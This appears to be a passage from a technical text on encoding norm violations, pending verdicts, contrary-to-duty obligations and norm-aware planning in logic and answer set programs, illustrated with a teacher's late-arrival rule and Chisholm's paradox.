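Z occurs nowhere else in the rule. In Prolog, `not done(A, Z, S, C)` succeeds only if Ada did nothing of any type in the permitted period. If she walked into room 5 at 10:05 and never reached room 4, the program does not report her. In first-order logic, the rule instead applies if there is at least one type of action that Ada did not perform in the period. For example, if she did not pay her taxes between 10:00 and 10:10, she has violated `ob101` even if she reached room 4 on time. Clingo rejects the rule because every variable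 must occur in some condition without `not`.

The five test cases suggested earlier for the teacher's norm would not catch the error in Prolog, since their logs contain only arrivals in the right room. A sixth case, in which a teacher enters the wrong room on time, does catch it. A check that every valid token has exactly one verdict after its deadline also catches it, because Ada has neither verdict under the Prolog reading and both under the logical reading.

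The printed rule for violating a prohibition has two errors. First, it uses the time of the agent instead of the time of the action. Agents have no time, so the rule never finds a violation. Second, it uses one variable for the agent under the prohibition and another for the agent who acts, so if only the first error is fixed, the rule can report the wrong agent. For example, suppose candidates may not enter an examination after 30 minutes. If an invigilator steps out and returns at minute 40, the program reports the invigilator, because some candidate is under the prohibition and somebody did the forbidden action.

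### Verdicts before the deadline

At 10:05 Ada is still on her way and the log is empty, so `not done` succeeds and the program already reports a violation. When she arrives at 10:08, the program withdraws this conclusion and derives that she conformed, but somebody may already have acted on the first report. The fault is worse when the program contains the timetable as a list of planned situations, which Ada needs if she is to use the program for guidance. On the first morning of term, it then reports that she has missed every class until the summer.

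The program makes the reverse mistake with prohibitions, reporting compliance too early. Ten minutes into an examination, it concludes that a candidate who has not arrived has complied with the ban on late entry. A verdict based on a logged action is final as soon as the action is logged, but the program cannot base a final verdict on the absence of an action until the period is over.

The program therefore needs the present time, here `now(605)`, and the deadline, which the relation `due` from the earlier rules on repeal supplies. These rules replace the one for violating an obligation:

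```
closed(N, S) :- due(N, S, D), now(T), T > D.

violate(A, N, S) :- normpos(A, obl(Y), S, C, N), valid(N, S),
                    not done(A, Y, S, C), closed(N, S).
pending(A, N, S) :- normpos(A, obl(Y), S, C, N), valid(N, S),
                    not done(A, Y, S, C), not closed(N, S).
```

At 10:05 the program derives `pending(ada, ob101, s1)`. The verdict is still pending at minute 610, because Ada can still arrive on time, and becomes a violation at minute 611. A prohibition needs the same treatment, with a deadline at the end of the forbidden period.

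`due` has a separate line for each norm, but a program can also work out the deadline from the time constraint, which is when the constraint closes. For example, `le(e, tdisp(b, 10))` closes 10 minutes after the situation begins. A constraint built with `and` closes at the earlier of its two closing times, and one built with `or` closes at the later. A constraint with only a lower limit never closes, so nobody can violate an obligation with that kind of constraint.

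The present time also matters for actions that are still going on. If `ob101` requires a stay in the room instead of an arrival, Ada's stay has no recorded end while she is teaching. Its constraint includes a test on that end, which fails, so at 10:20 the program reports a violation by a teacher who has been in the room since 9:55. The cure is to let an unfinished stay end provisionally at the present time:

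```
end(X, T) :- exit(X, T).
end(X, T) :- act_type(X, be_in(_)), not left(X), now(T).
left(X)   :- exit(X, _).
```

### What an empty log proves

The corrected rules still treat a missing entry as an omission. This is fair if every arrival in room 4 produces an entry, the reader was working during the whole period, and all its entries have reached the program. When most teachers are punctual, even a small failure rate in the reader can produce more false reports than real ones. Suppose teachers are on time for 980 of 1,000 classes and the reader misses 3% of arrivals. The program then reports the 20 real violations and about 29 that never happened.

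Strong negation lets the programmer use the closed world assumption only where it is justified. Here `complete(arrive(room4), s1)` is a fact that somebody enters, or that the program derives from the reader's own error log, when the record of arrivals has no gaps for that class:

```
-done(A, Y, S, C) :- normpos(A, obl(Y), S, C, N), closed(N, S),
                     complete(Y, S), not done(A, Y, S, C).

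violate(A, N, S) :- normpos(A, obl(Y), S, C, N), valid(N, S),
                    -done(A, Y, S, C).
unknown(A, N, S) :- normpos(A, obl(Y), S, C, N), valid(N, S),
                    closed(N, S), not done(A, Y, S, C),
                    not -done(A, Y, S, C).
```

The rule for `violate` again replaces the previous one. The verdicts now differ from those of the 2018 rules in three cases:

| Log | 2018 rules | Corrected rules |
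|---|---|---|
| No entry yet at 10:05 | Violated | Pending |
| Entry at 10:08 | Conformed | Conformed |
| Entry at 10:15, reader working throughout | Violated | Violated |
| Entry at 10:15, reader down until 10:12 | Violated | Unknown |
| No entry by 11:00, reader working throughout | Violated | Violated |
| No entry by 11:00, reader broken | Violated | Unknown |

In the fourth row, Ada may have come at 10:05, gone out for chalk and come back.

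*Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) uses a similar set of verdicts for software agents and robots. An obligation is fulfilled if the monitor observed the required action, violated if it did not observe that action but observed what every agent did, and unknown otherwise. The requirement to observe every agent is stricter than necessary when a norm binds only one. A broken reader in another building should not affect the verdict on Ada if the rest of the record shows that she did not come to room 4.

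A monitor can sometimes infer actions it did not observe. In Criado and Such's example, three robots move between six offices, and cameras cover only some of the corridors. No robot may move into an office that another one occupies. At the first step, the monitor sees robot r1 leave office a but does not see the other two move. At the next step, it sees r3 leave office a. So r3 must have entered a at the first step, when r1 was still there, and broken the norm. Robot r2 started in office d, from which it could reach only a and e, both of which were occupied. The monitor can conclude that r2 broke the norm without knowing which office it entered. This conclusion about r2 assumes that every robot moves at every step. If r2 could have stayed in d, it might not have broken the norm.

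The exhaustive version of this search quickly becomes too slow, so Criado and Such also give an approximate version that takes polynomial time. Simple rules can establish a lot in Ada's case. If she logged in to the computer in room 4 at 10:07, she was there by then. If she signed a form at 10:05 in a building 15 minutes away, she was not in room 4 by 10:10, and a rule can derive `-done` without any reader.

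The university still has to decide what to do with the unknown cases. If it always drops them, a teacher who is running late has a reason to unplug the reader. It could instead add a separate norm that teachers must sign in. A missing sign-in would then itself be a violation, and teachers would know in advance that a missing record will count against them. The university would need an exception for a broken reader.

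### The life cycle of a norm

In the 2018 rules, a norm token exists from the moment somebody enters the situation, and only the verdict on it changes. Other formalisms treat a norm as something that starts, runs and stops. Panagiotidi, Nieves and Vázquez-Salceda (2009), whose work Akinkunmi and Babalola consider the closest to their own, give each norm an activating condition, a maintenance condition and a deactivating condition. A norm becomes active when the activating condition holds, and stays active until the deactivating condition holds. The agent violates it if the maintenance condition fails while the norm is active. A rough version as a program is:

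```
active(N, T)   :- activating(N, T).
active(N, T+1) :- active(N, T), time(T+1), not deactivating(N, T+1).
violated(N, T) :- active(N, T), not maintained(N, T).
```

For Ada, the start of the class activates the norm, her presence in the room deactivates it, and the maintenance condition is that the time is no later than 10:10. At 10:05 the norm is active and the maintenance condition holds, so the program reports no violation. If she arrives at 10:15, the program derives a violation for each minute from 10:11 to 10:14. These four violations show how late she was, but they all describe one breach, so an enforcer should not fine her four times.

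Akinkunmi and Babalola object that this scheme does not name individual occasions. Their example is a garage that must repair a car within four days of receiving it. If the deactivating condition is just that the car has been repaired, last year's repair satisfies it. Adding an argument that identifies the visit would solve this, as it did for the library book and the invoice.

T-NORM gives every occasion its own object from the start. Fornara, Roshankish and Colombetti (2021), in *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions*, write a norm as nested rules. Ada's norm would look roughly like this:

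```
ON class E begins at T0, with teacher A in room V
THEN COMPUTE deadline = T0 + 10
     CREATE a relation R with debtor A
     ON   A arrives in V BEFORE the deadline
     THEN A fulfils R
     ELSE A violates R
```

The ELSE branch runs only when time runs out without the action, so a violation cannot appear before the deadline. For a prohibition, the designer swaps the two outcomes. T-NORM has no operators for obligation and prohibition, because the two branches already specify what counts as a breach.

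One of the paper's norms requires the owner of a vehicle that enters Milan's restricted zone between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. to pay 6 euros within 24 hours. The payment has to state which entry it is for, so one payment cannot cover two entries, whereas the single pizza delivery satisfied two obligations. The encoding also lets somebody other than the owner pay. Under the 2018 rules, only the obliged agent's own action counts, which suits an obligation to teach but not most debts, since someone else can usually pay them.

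A relation can also end without a verdict. In another of the paper's examples, a person with a positive Covid test may not leave home for 15 days unless the house catches fire. A fire triggers an exception to that one relation. As written, the exception does not expire, so a small fire on day 2 lets the person go out for the remaining 13 days.

Fornara and colleagues describe events in OWL, a standard language for ontologies. An OWL reasoner can infer that playing an audio file is a way of using it, so a ban on use covers playing. A logic program needs one rule for this, `act_type(X, use(F)) :- act_type(X, play(F)).` OWL makes the open world assumption, under which a statement missing from the data may still be true, so an OWL reasoner alone cannot conclude that Ada failed to come. T-NORM therefore uses production rules for that step. These have the form "if these conditions hold, do this"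 and treat a missing entry as false. T-NORM also assumes that nobody enters events after the fact. If a bank reports a payment a day after it was made, the database already contains a violation, and T-NORM has no construct for removing it. A logic program that derives its verdicts afresh corrects them in this case, as it does when a court annuls a norm.

### Matching expectations against events

A further approach starts with what ought to happen and looks for matching events. Alberti, Gavanelli and colleagues, in *Mapping Deontic Operators to Abductive Expectations*, use the same symbols as in the example of John's smoking: H (happened), E (should happen) and EN (should not happen). A norm is a rule that leads from events to expectations. This one lets Ada send a substitute instead of coming:

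```
H(begins(C), T0) -> E(arrives(ada, C), T1), T1 <= T0 + 10
                    or E(sends_substitute(ada, C), T1), T1 <= T0
```

Their own example also has two alternatives, since a customer who receives an offer must accept or refuse it before a deadline. The reasoning is abductive, which means the program looks for a set of assumptions that satisfies all the rules. Here the assumptions are expectations, and there are two possible sets, one for each alternative. A set is fulfilled if every E in it has a matching H and no EN has one, and otherwise it is violated. Ada has broken the norm only if neither set is fulfilled. The five-part head of `ob101` can hold only one type of action. Two separate tokens would oblige her both to come and to send somebody, so a programmer would have to define a broader type that includes both, such as covering the class.

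Alberti and colleagues distinguish open histories, to which events may still be added, from closed ones. In an open history, an expected event that has not happened is neither true nor false, so Ada's expectation is pending. If the history closes without the event, the expectation is violated. Their definitions leave out times, so a programmer has to decide when to close the history. Waiting until the end of the day is safe but slow. Closing it separately for each norm when its deadline passes gives the same result as `closed` above.

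The same machinery can assume events that nobody recorded. Chesani, De Masellis and colleagues (2016), in *Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs*, mark each activity in a process as always, never or possibly observable. Their example is a procedure for obtaining a permit to stay in Italy. In one branch, the applicant gets an identity certificate and then presents it. If a log shows the presentation but not the issue of the certificate, the program assumes that the certificate was issued beforehand and calls the log conditionally compliant. A log that needs no assumptions is strongly compliant. A log that shows activities from two mutually exclusive branches is non-compliant, because no assumption can make it fit the process.

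Applied to Ada's empty log, this method gives a violation if arrivals are always observable. If they are only possibly observable, it gives conditional compliance, with the assumption that she arrived unrecorded between 10:00 and 10:10. Stating the assumption is useful because the enforcer then knows what to ask her. But the name "conditional compliance" is too favourable, because the method searches only for completions that comply, and the log fits equally well with Ada not having arrived. If no one has specified which activities are observable, Chesani and colleagues treat them all as possibly observable, so no agent can violate a norm merely by doing nothing.

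Specifying which activities are always or never observable also saves time. Chesani and colleagues tested their method on the admission procedure of a university in Frankfurt, which they had extended to 29 activities. For a log with 15 events, checking whether any completion of the log complied took about 11 minutes when they had marked none of the activities this way, and less than a second when they had marked half of them.

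### What an enforcer needs from the report

A report should make it possible to count breaches correctly. In the organisations that Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012), in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*, describe, an agent that misses an obligation incurs one sanction, but an agent that breaks a prohibition incurs one each time. Their example is a ban on submitting papers longer than 8 pages, which an author breaks again with every long paper. The conclusion `violate(A, N, S)` cannot show this. If a driver parks three times during one rainstorm, the program derives a single violation, because the agent, norm and situation are the same. For prohibitions the head should include the action:

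```
breach(A, N, S, X) :- normpos(A, pro(Y), S, C, N), valid(N, S),
                      act_type(X, Y), actor(A, X), sat(X, S, C).
```

An enforcer may also want to know why the agent did it. Two driverless taxis may do the same speed on the same road, one to save time and the other because the passenger is having a medical emergency. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, use this pair to argue that detecting violations is not enough. They define disobedience as intentional violation and divide it into four types, which they separate from unintentional violation. In their scheme, each type leads to a different response. Ada could fit any of them:

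| Type | Why Ada was late | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | She slept in and hoped that nobody would notice | Sanction, and a check on the monitoring |
| Exception | She stopped to help an injured student | Record the breach, and waive or reduce the sanction |
| Civil disobedience | She announced that she was protesting against the rule and would accept the penalty | Sanction, and pass the protest to whoever reviews the rules |
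| Trolling | She boasts about it, offers no reason and wants the penalty | Sanction, and keep the case out of the review of the rules |
| Unintentional violation | The timetable gave the wrong room | A milder response, and better information |

An "exception" in this scheme is closer to the dean's forgiveness than to a "not excused" condition. Slavkovik and colleagues keep the breach on record with the status "breached_waived" and put the waiver in a separate enforcement policy. Waivers therefore leave the norm unchanged, and a university can still count how often it waives the sanction for that norm.

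The enforcer needs more than the log to classify a case. Slavkovik and colleagues' record of a case contains the actor, the act, the time, the context, the evidence, an account of what happened and any argument the agent offers. If something is missing or inconsistent, someone tries to complete the record before classifying the case, and later changes stay visible as reclassifications. A checker can supply the actor, the norm, the situation, the deadline and the log entries it used, and report whether the log was complete. Ada has to supply the account and any argument.

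Their scheme is a design based on six examples, and they have not built or tested it. It opens a case when the institution observes an event. This is a problem for `ob101`, because a teacher who never comes produces no event. The checker would have to create one when the deadline passes, much as T-NORM's ELSE branch does.

Direct disobedience is also the default category for any breach that fits none of the other types. If Ada honestly forgot the class and cannot prove it, her excuse fails validation, and the record lists her breach as deliberate. A sixth category for breaches with an unproved excuse would avoid this.

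## Encoding obligations that arise from a violation

Breaking a norm often creates a new obligation. A borrower who misses a payment has to correct it after the lender's notice, and a university might require a teacher who breaks `ob101` to hold a replacement class within a week. Logicians call these contrary-to-duty obligations. A program has to derive the new obligation from the violation, and a report on Ada should still show that she had the original obligation and violated it. Several published encodings derive the new obligation but lose the record of the original one and its violation.

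### Jones and the fence

The standard example comes from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who published it in 1963:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

Kowalski and Satoh write these four sentences in standard deontic logic as O go, O (go → tell), not-go → O not-tell, and not-go. O tell follows from the first two and O not-tell from the last two. The logic also has an axiom against contradictory obligations, so the four formulas are inconsistent, even though the sentences they represent make sense together.

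An obligation that arises from a violation can hold at the same time as the obligation that was violated. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* repeats an example in which there ought to be no dogs. If there are no dogs, there ought to be no warning signs, and if there are dogs, there ought to be a warning sign. There are dogs, so the owner still ought to get rid of them and also ought to put up a sign for as long as they are there. Timing does not separate these two duties, whereas one could say that the duty to go lapses once it is too late to leave and that the duty to keep quiet only begins then.

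Hatschka and colleagues use the fence example, which adds an exception. There must be no fence, but if there is one, it must be white, and if the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence. Standard deontic logic fails here too. Having a white fence entails having a fence, so in this logic the duty to have a white fence implies a duty to have a fence, which contradicts the ban.

Under the original rules, an inland owner with a white fence has broken the ban on fences but met the obligation that follows from breaking it, while the owner of a brown fence has broken two norms. As Hatschka and colleagues put it, a white fence improves the situation, but the fence itself remains undesirable. Treating the white paint as a second exception, as in "there may be a fence if it is white", would lose this distinction, because an inland owner with a white fence would have done nothing wrong and would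 be in the same position as a neighbour with no fence.

### A rule that names the broken norm

If every norm has a name, the fence needs very little new machinery:

```
obl(neg(fence), f1) :- not by_sea.
obl(white, f2)      :- viol(f1).
viol(N) :- obl(X, N), opp(X, Y), holds(Y).
opp(neg(fence), fence).   opp(white, neg(white)).
```

For a brown fence inland, the record is `holds(fence)` and `holds(neg(white))`, and the program derives `viol(f1)`, `obl(white, f2)` and `viol(f2)`. For a white fence inland, it derives only `viol(f1)` and `obl(white, f2)`. Adding `by_sea` removes the ban, the violation and the obligation to paint the fence white. A more literal translation of "if there is a fence" would use `holds(fence)` as the body of the rule for `f2`, but it would oblige owners by the sea to paint their fences white.

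For Jones, the literal body is the right one:

```
opp(go, neg(go)).      opp(neg(go), go).
opp(tell, neg(tell)).  opp(neg(tell), tell).
obl(go, n1).
obl(tell, n2)      :- obl(go, n1), not viol(n1).
obl(neg(tell), n3) :- holds(neg(go)).
holds(neg(go)).
```

With the same rule for `viol`, the answer set contains `obl(go, n1)`, `viol(n1)` and `obl(neg(tell), n3)`, so it keeps both the first duty and its violation. The body of `n3` is the fact that Jones stays at home, because he should not announce a visit he will not make, even if he has a good excuse. The rule for `n2` uses the duty to go rather than the fact that Jones goes, because a duty to tell that began when he left the house could come too late.

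The same pattern works for Ada. In the five-part notation, the duty to hold a replacement class within 10,080 minutes, or seven days, is:

```
normpos(A, obl(replace(E)), S,
        and(le(e, tdisp(b, 10080)), ge(e, b)), cd1) :-
    violate(A, ob101, S), fully(occurring(E), S).
```

The rules that find breaches of `ob101` also find breaches of `cd1`, once `cd1` has a deadline in `due`. If Ada does nothing, the program eventually derives both `violate(ada, ob101, s1)` and `violate(ada, cd1, s1)`. A false or premature report is now more harmful, because the program also derives an obligation for Ada to hold a replacement class.

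### Weak constraints with levels

Hatschka and colleagues take a different route. They use weak constraints, which an answer set may break at a cost. In Clingo, such a constraint looks like this:

```
:~ -o(go). [1@2, n1]
```

If the body holds in an answer set, that set gets a penalty of 1 at level 2. The solver first minimizes the total penalty at the highest level, and compares lower levels only among the sets that tie. The label `n1` matters because Clingo counts two penalties as one if they have the same weight, level and label. The label does not appear in the answer set.

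All of the paper's encodings share a set of rules, the common core. Here it is in Clingo's notation, without its auxiliary predicates:

```
o(X) ; -o(X)   :- act(X).
f(X) ; -f(X)   :- act(X).
do(X) ; -do(X) :- act(X).
:- o(X), f(X).
:- o(X), -do(X).
:- f(X), do(X).
:~ o(X). [1@1, o, X]
:~ f(X). [1@1, f, X]
```

The semicolon in a head means "or". For each action, the solver guesses whether it is obligatory, whether it is forbidden and whether the agent does it. The integrity constraints remove the guesses that the paper considers inconsistent, and the two weak constraints remove obligations and prohibitions that nothing calls for. Chisholm's norms then take one line each, following the paper's patterns for ordinary, conditional and contrary-to-duty obligations:

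```
act(go).  act(tell).
:~ -o(go).            [1@2, n1]
:~ do(go), -o(tell).  [1@2, n2]
:~ -do(go), -f(tell). [1@2, n3]
```

In the optimal answer set before Jones decides anything, he goes and tells, and both actions are obligatory. If the fact `-do(go)` records that he stays at home, the optimal answer set contains `f(tell)`, which correctly forbids him to tell.

But the same answer set also contains `-o(go)`, which means that going is not obligatory. It must, because the core excludes any set in which an action is obligatory and the agent does not do it. Hatschka and colleagues list the four consistent combinations for a single action, and none includes an unfulfilled obligation. The breach shows up only as the cost of 1 at level 2.

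That cost does not show whether Jones broke the norm or a more important one overrode it. In another of the paper's examples, a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but their child has an emergency. Keeping the promise is at level 2 and caring for the child is at level 3. If the parent goes to the hospital, the answer set costs 1 at level 2. The cost at that level is the same if the child is well and the parent just doesn't turn up for dinner.

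Putting a name into the answer set helps a little. These lines replace the constraint for `n1`:

```
missed(n1) :- -o(go).
:~ missed(N). [1@2, N]
```

An auditor can now see which norm Jones did not meet, but the program would mark the parent at the hospital the same way as the parent who forgot. Distinguishing the two requires another rule that checks for a conflicting higher-level duty.

Levels work well for ranking norms. Hatschka and colleagues draw an arrow from each obligation to every less important one. Obligations with no outgoing arrows get level 2. The method then removes them, gives level 3 to those that now have no outgoing arrows, and so on. Weights handle minor obligations that add up. If three of them together matter as much as one major obligation, each gets weight k and the major one gets 3k, all at the same level. This approach suits a program that chooses what to do next,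 and the paper tests it on a filter for a Pac-Man player's moves.

### Constraints that a breach switches off

*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* represents norms as integrity constraints but lets a breach disable them, so that a broken norm need not leave the program without an answer set. Its version of Chisholm's sentences is:

```
-go :- not go, not -go.
:- go, not tell.
:- -go, not -tell.
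-go.
```

The first line works like the rule `ic :- monday, not ic`, and leaves no answer set if nothing else in the program derives `go` or `-go`. If a fact or another rule derives `-go`, the line has no effect. Without the last line, and with the solver free to choose whether Jones goes and whether he tells, the program has two answer sets, {go, tell} and {-go, -tell}. Adding the last line leaves only {-go, -tell}.

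Jones therefore gets the right advice again, and there is no paradox. But nothing in the answer set indicates that he should have gone. Deleting the first line, the only one that expresses his duty to go, leaves the answer set unchanged. After the breach, the program therefore does not distinguish between a Jones who neglected his duty to visit his neighbours and one who never had that duty.

The paper also has a version that leaves a trace, by giving the constraint a name:

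```
ignore_obligation :- not go, not ignore_obligation.
ignore_obligation :- -go.
```

Its longest example uses such names throughout. John has borrowed Smith's car and must return it, by noon and with the battery as charged as before. If the car is wrecked, the program derives `fail_to_return_car`. If John falls ill at 8 and returns the car at 14:00, it derives `fail_to_return_by_noon`. This looks like a violation report, but the names really record excuses. The rule for the late return, slightly shortened, is:

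```
fail_to_return_by_noon :- borrowed_car, sick.
```

The rule's body does not mention the time of return. If John is ill at 8:00 but still brings the car back at 11:00, the program derives that he failed to return it by noon. If he is well and returns it at 14:00 without an excuse, no rule derives the name, the constraint still applies, and the program has no answer set. The program therefore cannot report the late return that Smith has most reason to complain about. A rule that derives the name from the late return would correct both cases.

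A similar problem arises when an agent also violates the obligation that the first violation triggered. In an example by Forrester, nobody may kill, but anyone who does kill must kill gently. The paper's encoding lifts the ban once a killing occurs but keeps the duty to kill gently as a plain constraint. The paper notes that Smith then cannot kill without killing gently. In reality an agent can kill violently, and if a log contains such a killing, the program has no answer set.

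### Preferred ways of satisfying goals

Kowalski and Satoh represent an obligation as a goal that must come true, and they allow for violations within the goal itself. To make p obligatory but breakable, the programmer writes the goal "p or s", where s is a worse state of affairs, and states that models with p are better than models with s. Their framework has four parts: a logic program, a set of goals, a set of candidate assumptions, and a ranking of models. The task is to choose assumptions that make all the goals true, such that no other choice gives a better model.

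Rules with a worse alternative to compliance are common in practice. For example, "nobody keeps a library book after the return date" becomes "anyone who keeps a book after the return date is liable to a fine", which is always true in a library that fines people. The alternatives can also be written as rules in the program. In another example, the goal is to deal with every threat, and three rules define dealing with a threat as eliminating it within 3 time units, escaping within 5, or submitting later. A fourth response can be added with one more rule, without changing the goal.

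The first of two encodings of Chisholm's sentences has the goals "if Jones goes, he tells" and "if he does not go, he does not tell", with a preference for models in which he goes. The best model is {go, tell}. Removing `go` from the candidate assumptions, to record that Jones does not go, leaves the empty set as the only model. This model is correct, since Jones neither goes nor tells, but it does not show that he violated his obligation to go.

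The second encoding adds a separate sanction to each sentence and prefers models with fewer sanctions. It translates easily into Clingo:

```
{go ; tell}.
sanction(1) :- not go.
sanction(2) :- go, not tell.
sanction(3) :- not go, tell.
:~ sanction(N). [1@1, N]
```

The first line lets the solver include or omit `go` and `tell` independently. The best answer set is {go, tell}. Adding the constraint `:- go.`, which records that Jones stays at home, changes the best answer set to {sanction(1)}, which matches Kowalski and Satoh's result. The number identifies the sentence that Jones broke. An older proposal by Anderson used a single sanction for every obligation, so it would show only that Jones had broken some obligation.

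*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* objects to Anderson's sanctions because some duties, such as kindness to strangers, carry no penalty. This is less of a problem here, because `sanction(1)` can be a mark, with or without a fine attached. Kowalski and Satoh count as obligatory whatever is true in all the best models. Strangely, this means that once Jones has failed to go, his duty to go is replaced by a duty not to go, although the breach remains on record.

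The sanctions also keep the goals satisfiable after a second breach. Kowalski and Satoh find that without sanctions, no model of Forrester's example satisfies the goals once somebody has killed violently. With sanctions, the best model contains both an ordinary and a severe penalty.

### When the lost duty matters

Here are the results for the two ways in which Jones can stay at home. The row on goals refers to the version with sanctions:

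| Encoding | Jones keeps quiet | Jones says he is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Rule with a named norm | `obl(go, n1)`, `viol(n1)` | `obl(go, n1)`, `viol(n1)`, `viol(n3)` |
| Weak constraints | `-o(go)`, cost 1 at level 2 | `-o(go)`, `-f(tell)`, cost 2 at level 2 |
| Constraint that a breach switches off | `-go`, `-tell` | No answer set |
| Goals with sanctions | `sanction(1)` | `tell`, `sanction(1)`, `sanction(3)` |

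If Jones only wants to know what to do this evening, any row in which he keeps quiet is enough, because he can no longer give his neighbours the help they needed in the afternoon. The dogs' owner can still remove them, but the 2025 encoding returns only the dogs and a warning sign. An owner who follows it would put up the sign without being told to remove the dogs. Even a program that only gives advice should therefore keep the first obligation if the agent can still meet it.

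For an enforcer, the loss nearly always matters. The university cannot fine Ada under `ob101` on the strength of an answer set that contains `-o(arrive)`. It cannot count her breaches either, and many rules depend on a count. If a teacher who is late three times has to see the dean, the rule needs the individual violations:

```
see_dean(A) :- holds(role(A, teacher), _),
               #count { S : violate(A, ob101, S) } >= 3.
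```

This works with the first encoding, and with named sanctions if they also include the occasion. A total cost of 3 might mean that Ada was late three times, or that three teachers were late once each.

One can also combine the methods. Rules with named norms can derive from the log which agent violated which norm, and a second program with weak constraints can take these conclusions as facts and search for the best next action.

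### Notify, repair, sanction

Akinkunmi and Babalola (2021) also base their enforcement scheme on named violations. They treat a violation as something the agent does over a period of time, so it can trigger a norm just as a class can. For an obligation, this is the longest period in which the agent could have complied, which for Ada is 10:00 to 10:10. For a prohibition, it is the time of the forbidden act.

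Enforcement then needs three more norms. The enforcing agent must notify the offender of a repair and its deadline. The offender must carry out the repair in time. If the offender does not, the enforcer must impose a sanction. Suppose that the registrar has two days to notify Ada, that she then has seven days to hold the replacement class, and that the registrar has 14 days to fine her if she doesn't. With `within(N)` short for the constraint that the action ends within N minutes of the start of the situation, the three norms are roughly:

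```
normpos(P, obl(notify(A, S)), v(A, S), within(2880), nt1) :-
    registrar(P), liable(A, ob101, S).
normpos(A, obl(replace(S)), m(A, S), within(10080), rs1) :-
    notified(A, S).
normpos(P, obl(fine(A, S)), w(A, S), within(20160), sn1) :-
    registrar(P), violate(A, rs1, m(A, S)).
```

`v(A, S)` names the situation that begins when Ada becomes liable, `m(A, S)` the one that begins when she receives the notice, and `w(A, S)` the one that begins when she misses the repair deadline. If the registrar notifies her at 9:00 on Tuesday, she has until 9:00 the following Tuesday to make the repair. A replacement class on Friday fulfills the repair obligation, so she owes no fine, but the violation of `ob101` stays on record.

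Since these norms have the same form as `ob101`, the same rules check the registrar. A registrar who does not write breaks `nt1`, and Ada then never acquires the duty to repair, so nobody can fine her. Akinkunmi and Babalola allow for the regimentation of enforcers, which means designing the system so that they cannot break their norms. For instance, the registrar's notice could be an automatic email. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* discusses another remedy, metanorms, which require agents to sanction both those who break a norm and those who fail to sanction violators.

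The two papers differ on whether repairing a violation prevents punishment. In *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, every violation brings both a duty to repair and a punishment, so Ada would pay the fine even if she held the replacement class. Akinkunmi and Babalola reserve the sanction for agents who don't repair. Which is better depends on the harm. A replacement class makes up for most of what the students lost, but few people think a burglar should go unpunished because he returned the television.

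The program must first determine whether Ada is liable, and the 2021 paper is unclear on this point. Suppose that `ob101` has two contrary-to-duty norms: `cd1`, to hold a replacement class within seven days, and `cd2`, to write to the students on the same day. Ada writes to the students but holds no class. According to the paper's introduction, an agent is liable only if the agent has "failed to conform to all contrary to duty norms". This can mean that Ada kept none of them, in which case she is not liable, or that she did not keep them all, in which case she is. Under the formal definition later in the paper, she is liable, because the definition requires only that she violated at least one contrary-to-duty norm or that the original norm has none. The two readings give the same result when there is only one contrary-to-duty norm.

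The abstract of the 2020 journal article by Akinkunmi and Babalola supports the formal definition, since it says that an agent escapes liability by complying with "all relevant" contrary-to-duty norms. As a program, the definition is:

```
has_ctd(N) :- ctd(N, _).
liable(A, N, S) :- violate(A, N, S), not has_ctd(N).
liable(A, N, S) :- violate(A, N, S), ctd(N, M), violate(A, M, S).
```

Ada then gets two chances to hold the class. If `cd1` is the only contrary-to-duty norm, she becomes liable after seven days, the registrar has two more days to write, and she has another seven days after the notice. Up to 16 days can therefore pass before she faces a fine. The registrar's two days must run from the moment she becomes liable, because if they ran from the missed class, they would be over before the registrar had any duty to write.

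A university might want the other reading, for example if it accepts either a replacement class or a recorded lecture as sufficient. The obvious program for that is:

```
liable(A, N, S) :- violate(A, N, S), not kept(A, N, S).
kept(A, N, S)   :- ctd(N, M), conform(A, M, S).
```

This already makes Ada liable at 10:11, so the rule also needs a condition that the deadlines of all the contrary-to-duty norms have passed.

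## Planning when norms can be broken

The programs so far read a record of what Ada has already done. Suppose it is 9:45 and she is still at home because her alarm clock failed. She can no longer keep every rule, so she wants to know which way of getting to class breaks the least. A program can find this with almost the same norms and the same rules for detecting breaches, but it generates the actions as candidate plans instead of reading them from a log.

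### Generate, test and optimise

```
option(walk, 70).      option(bus, 14).
option(car_park, 12).  option(fire_lane, 6).
{ choose(P) : option(P, _) } = 1.
arrive(M) :- choose(P), option(P, M).
:- arrive(M), M > 60.
breach(ob101, 1) :- arrive(M), M > 10.
breach(fire3, 3) :- choose(fire_lane).
:~ breach(N, P). [P@2, N]
:~ arrive(M). [M@1]
```

The numbers in the `option` facts are the minutes after 10:00 at which Ada would reach her class. With `car_park` and `fire_lane`, she drives and leaves the car in the named place. The line in curly brackets generates the plans by making the solver choose exactly one option. The constraint tests them and removes walking because the class ends at minute 60. The `breach` rules work out which norms each remaining plan would break, and the weak constraints select the plan with the lowest penalty, or the earliest arrival if penalties are equal.

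The bus and the car park both break `ob101`, which carries a penalty of 1. The fire lane gets Ada there on time but carries a penalty of 3. The solver picks the car park, which is two minutes faster than the bus, and the answer set contains `breach(ob101, 1)`, so she knows before she leaves which norm she will break. Swapping levels 2 and 1 gives arrival time priority, and the solver then picks the fire lane.

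Writing `ob101` as an integrity constraint would make the plan worse. Only the fire lane gets her there by minute 10, so the constraint would rule out every other plan and force her to commit the more serious violation to satisfy a minor norm.

### Penalties attached to rule labels

Tummala and Inclezan use this pattern with policies in AOPL, the language of labelled rules and defaults. Their main example is a driverless car on a map of 14 locations. They add a statement to the language that gives a rule's label a number of points:

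```
penalty(r6(L), 3)
penalty(r1(L1,L2,S,S1), 1) if S - S1 < 10
penalty(r1(L1,L2,S,S1), 2) if S - S1 >= 10, S - S1 < 20
penalty(r1(L1,L2,S,S1), 3) if S - S1 >= 20
```

Rule `r6(L)` obliges the car to stop at L when pedestrians are crossing there. Rule `r1` normally forbids driving from L1 to L2 at a speed S more than 5 mph above the limit S1 when S1 is under 55.

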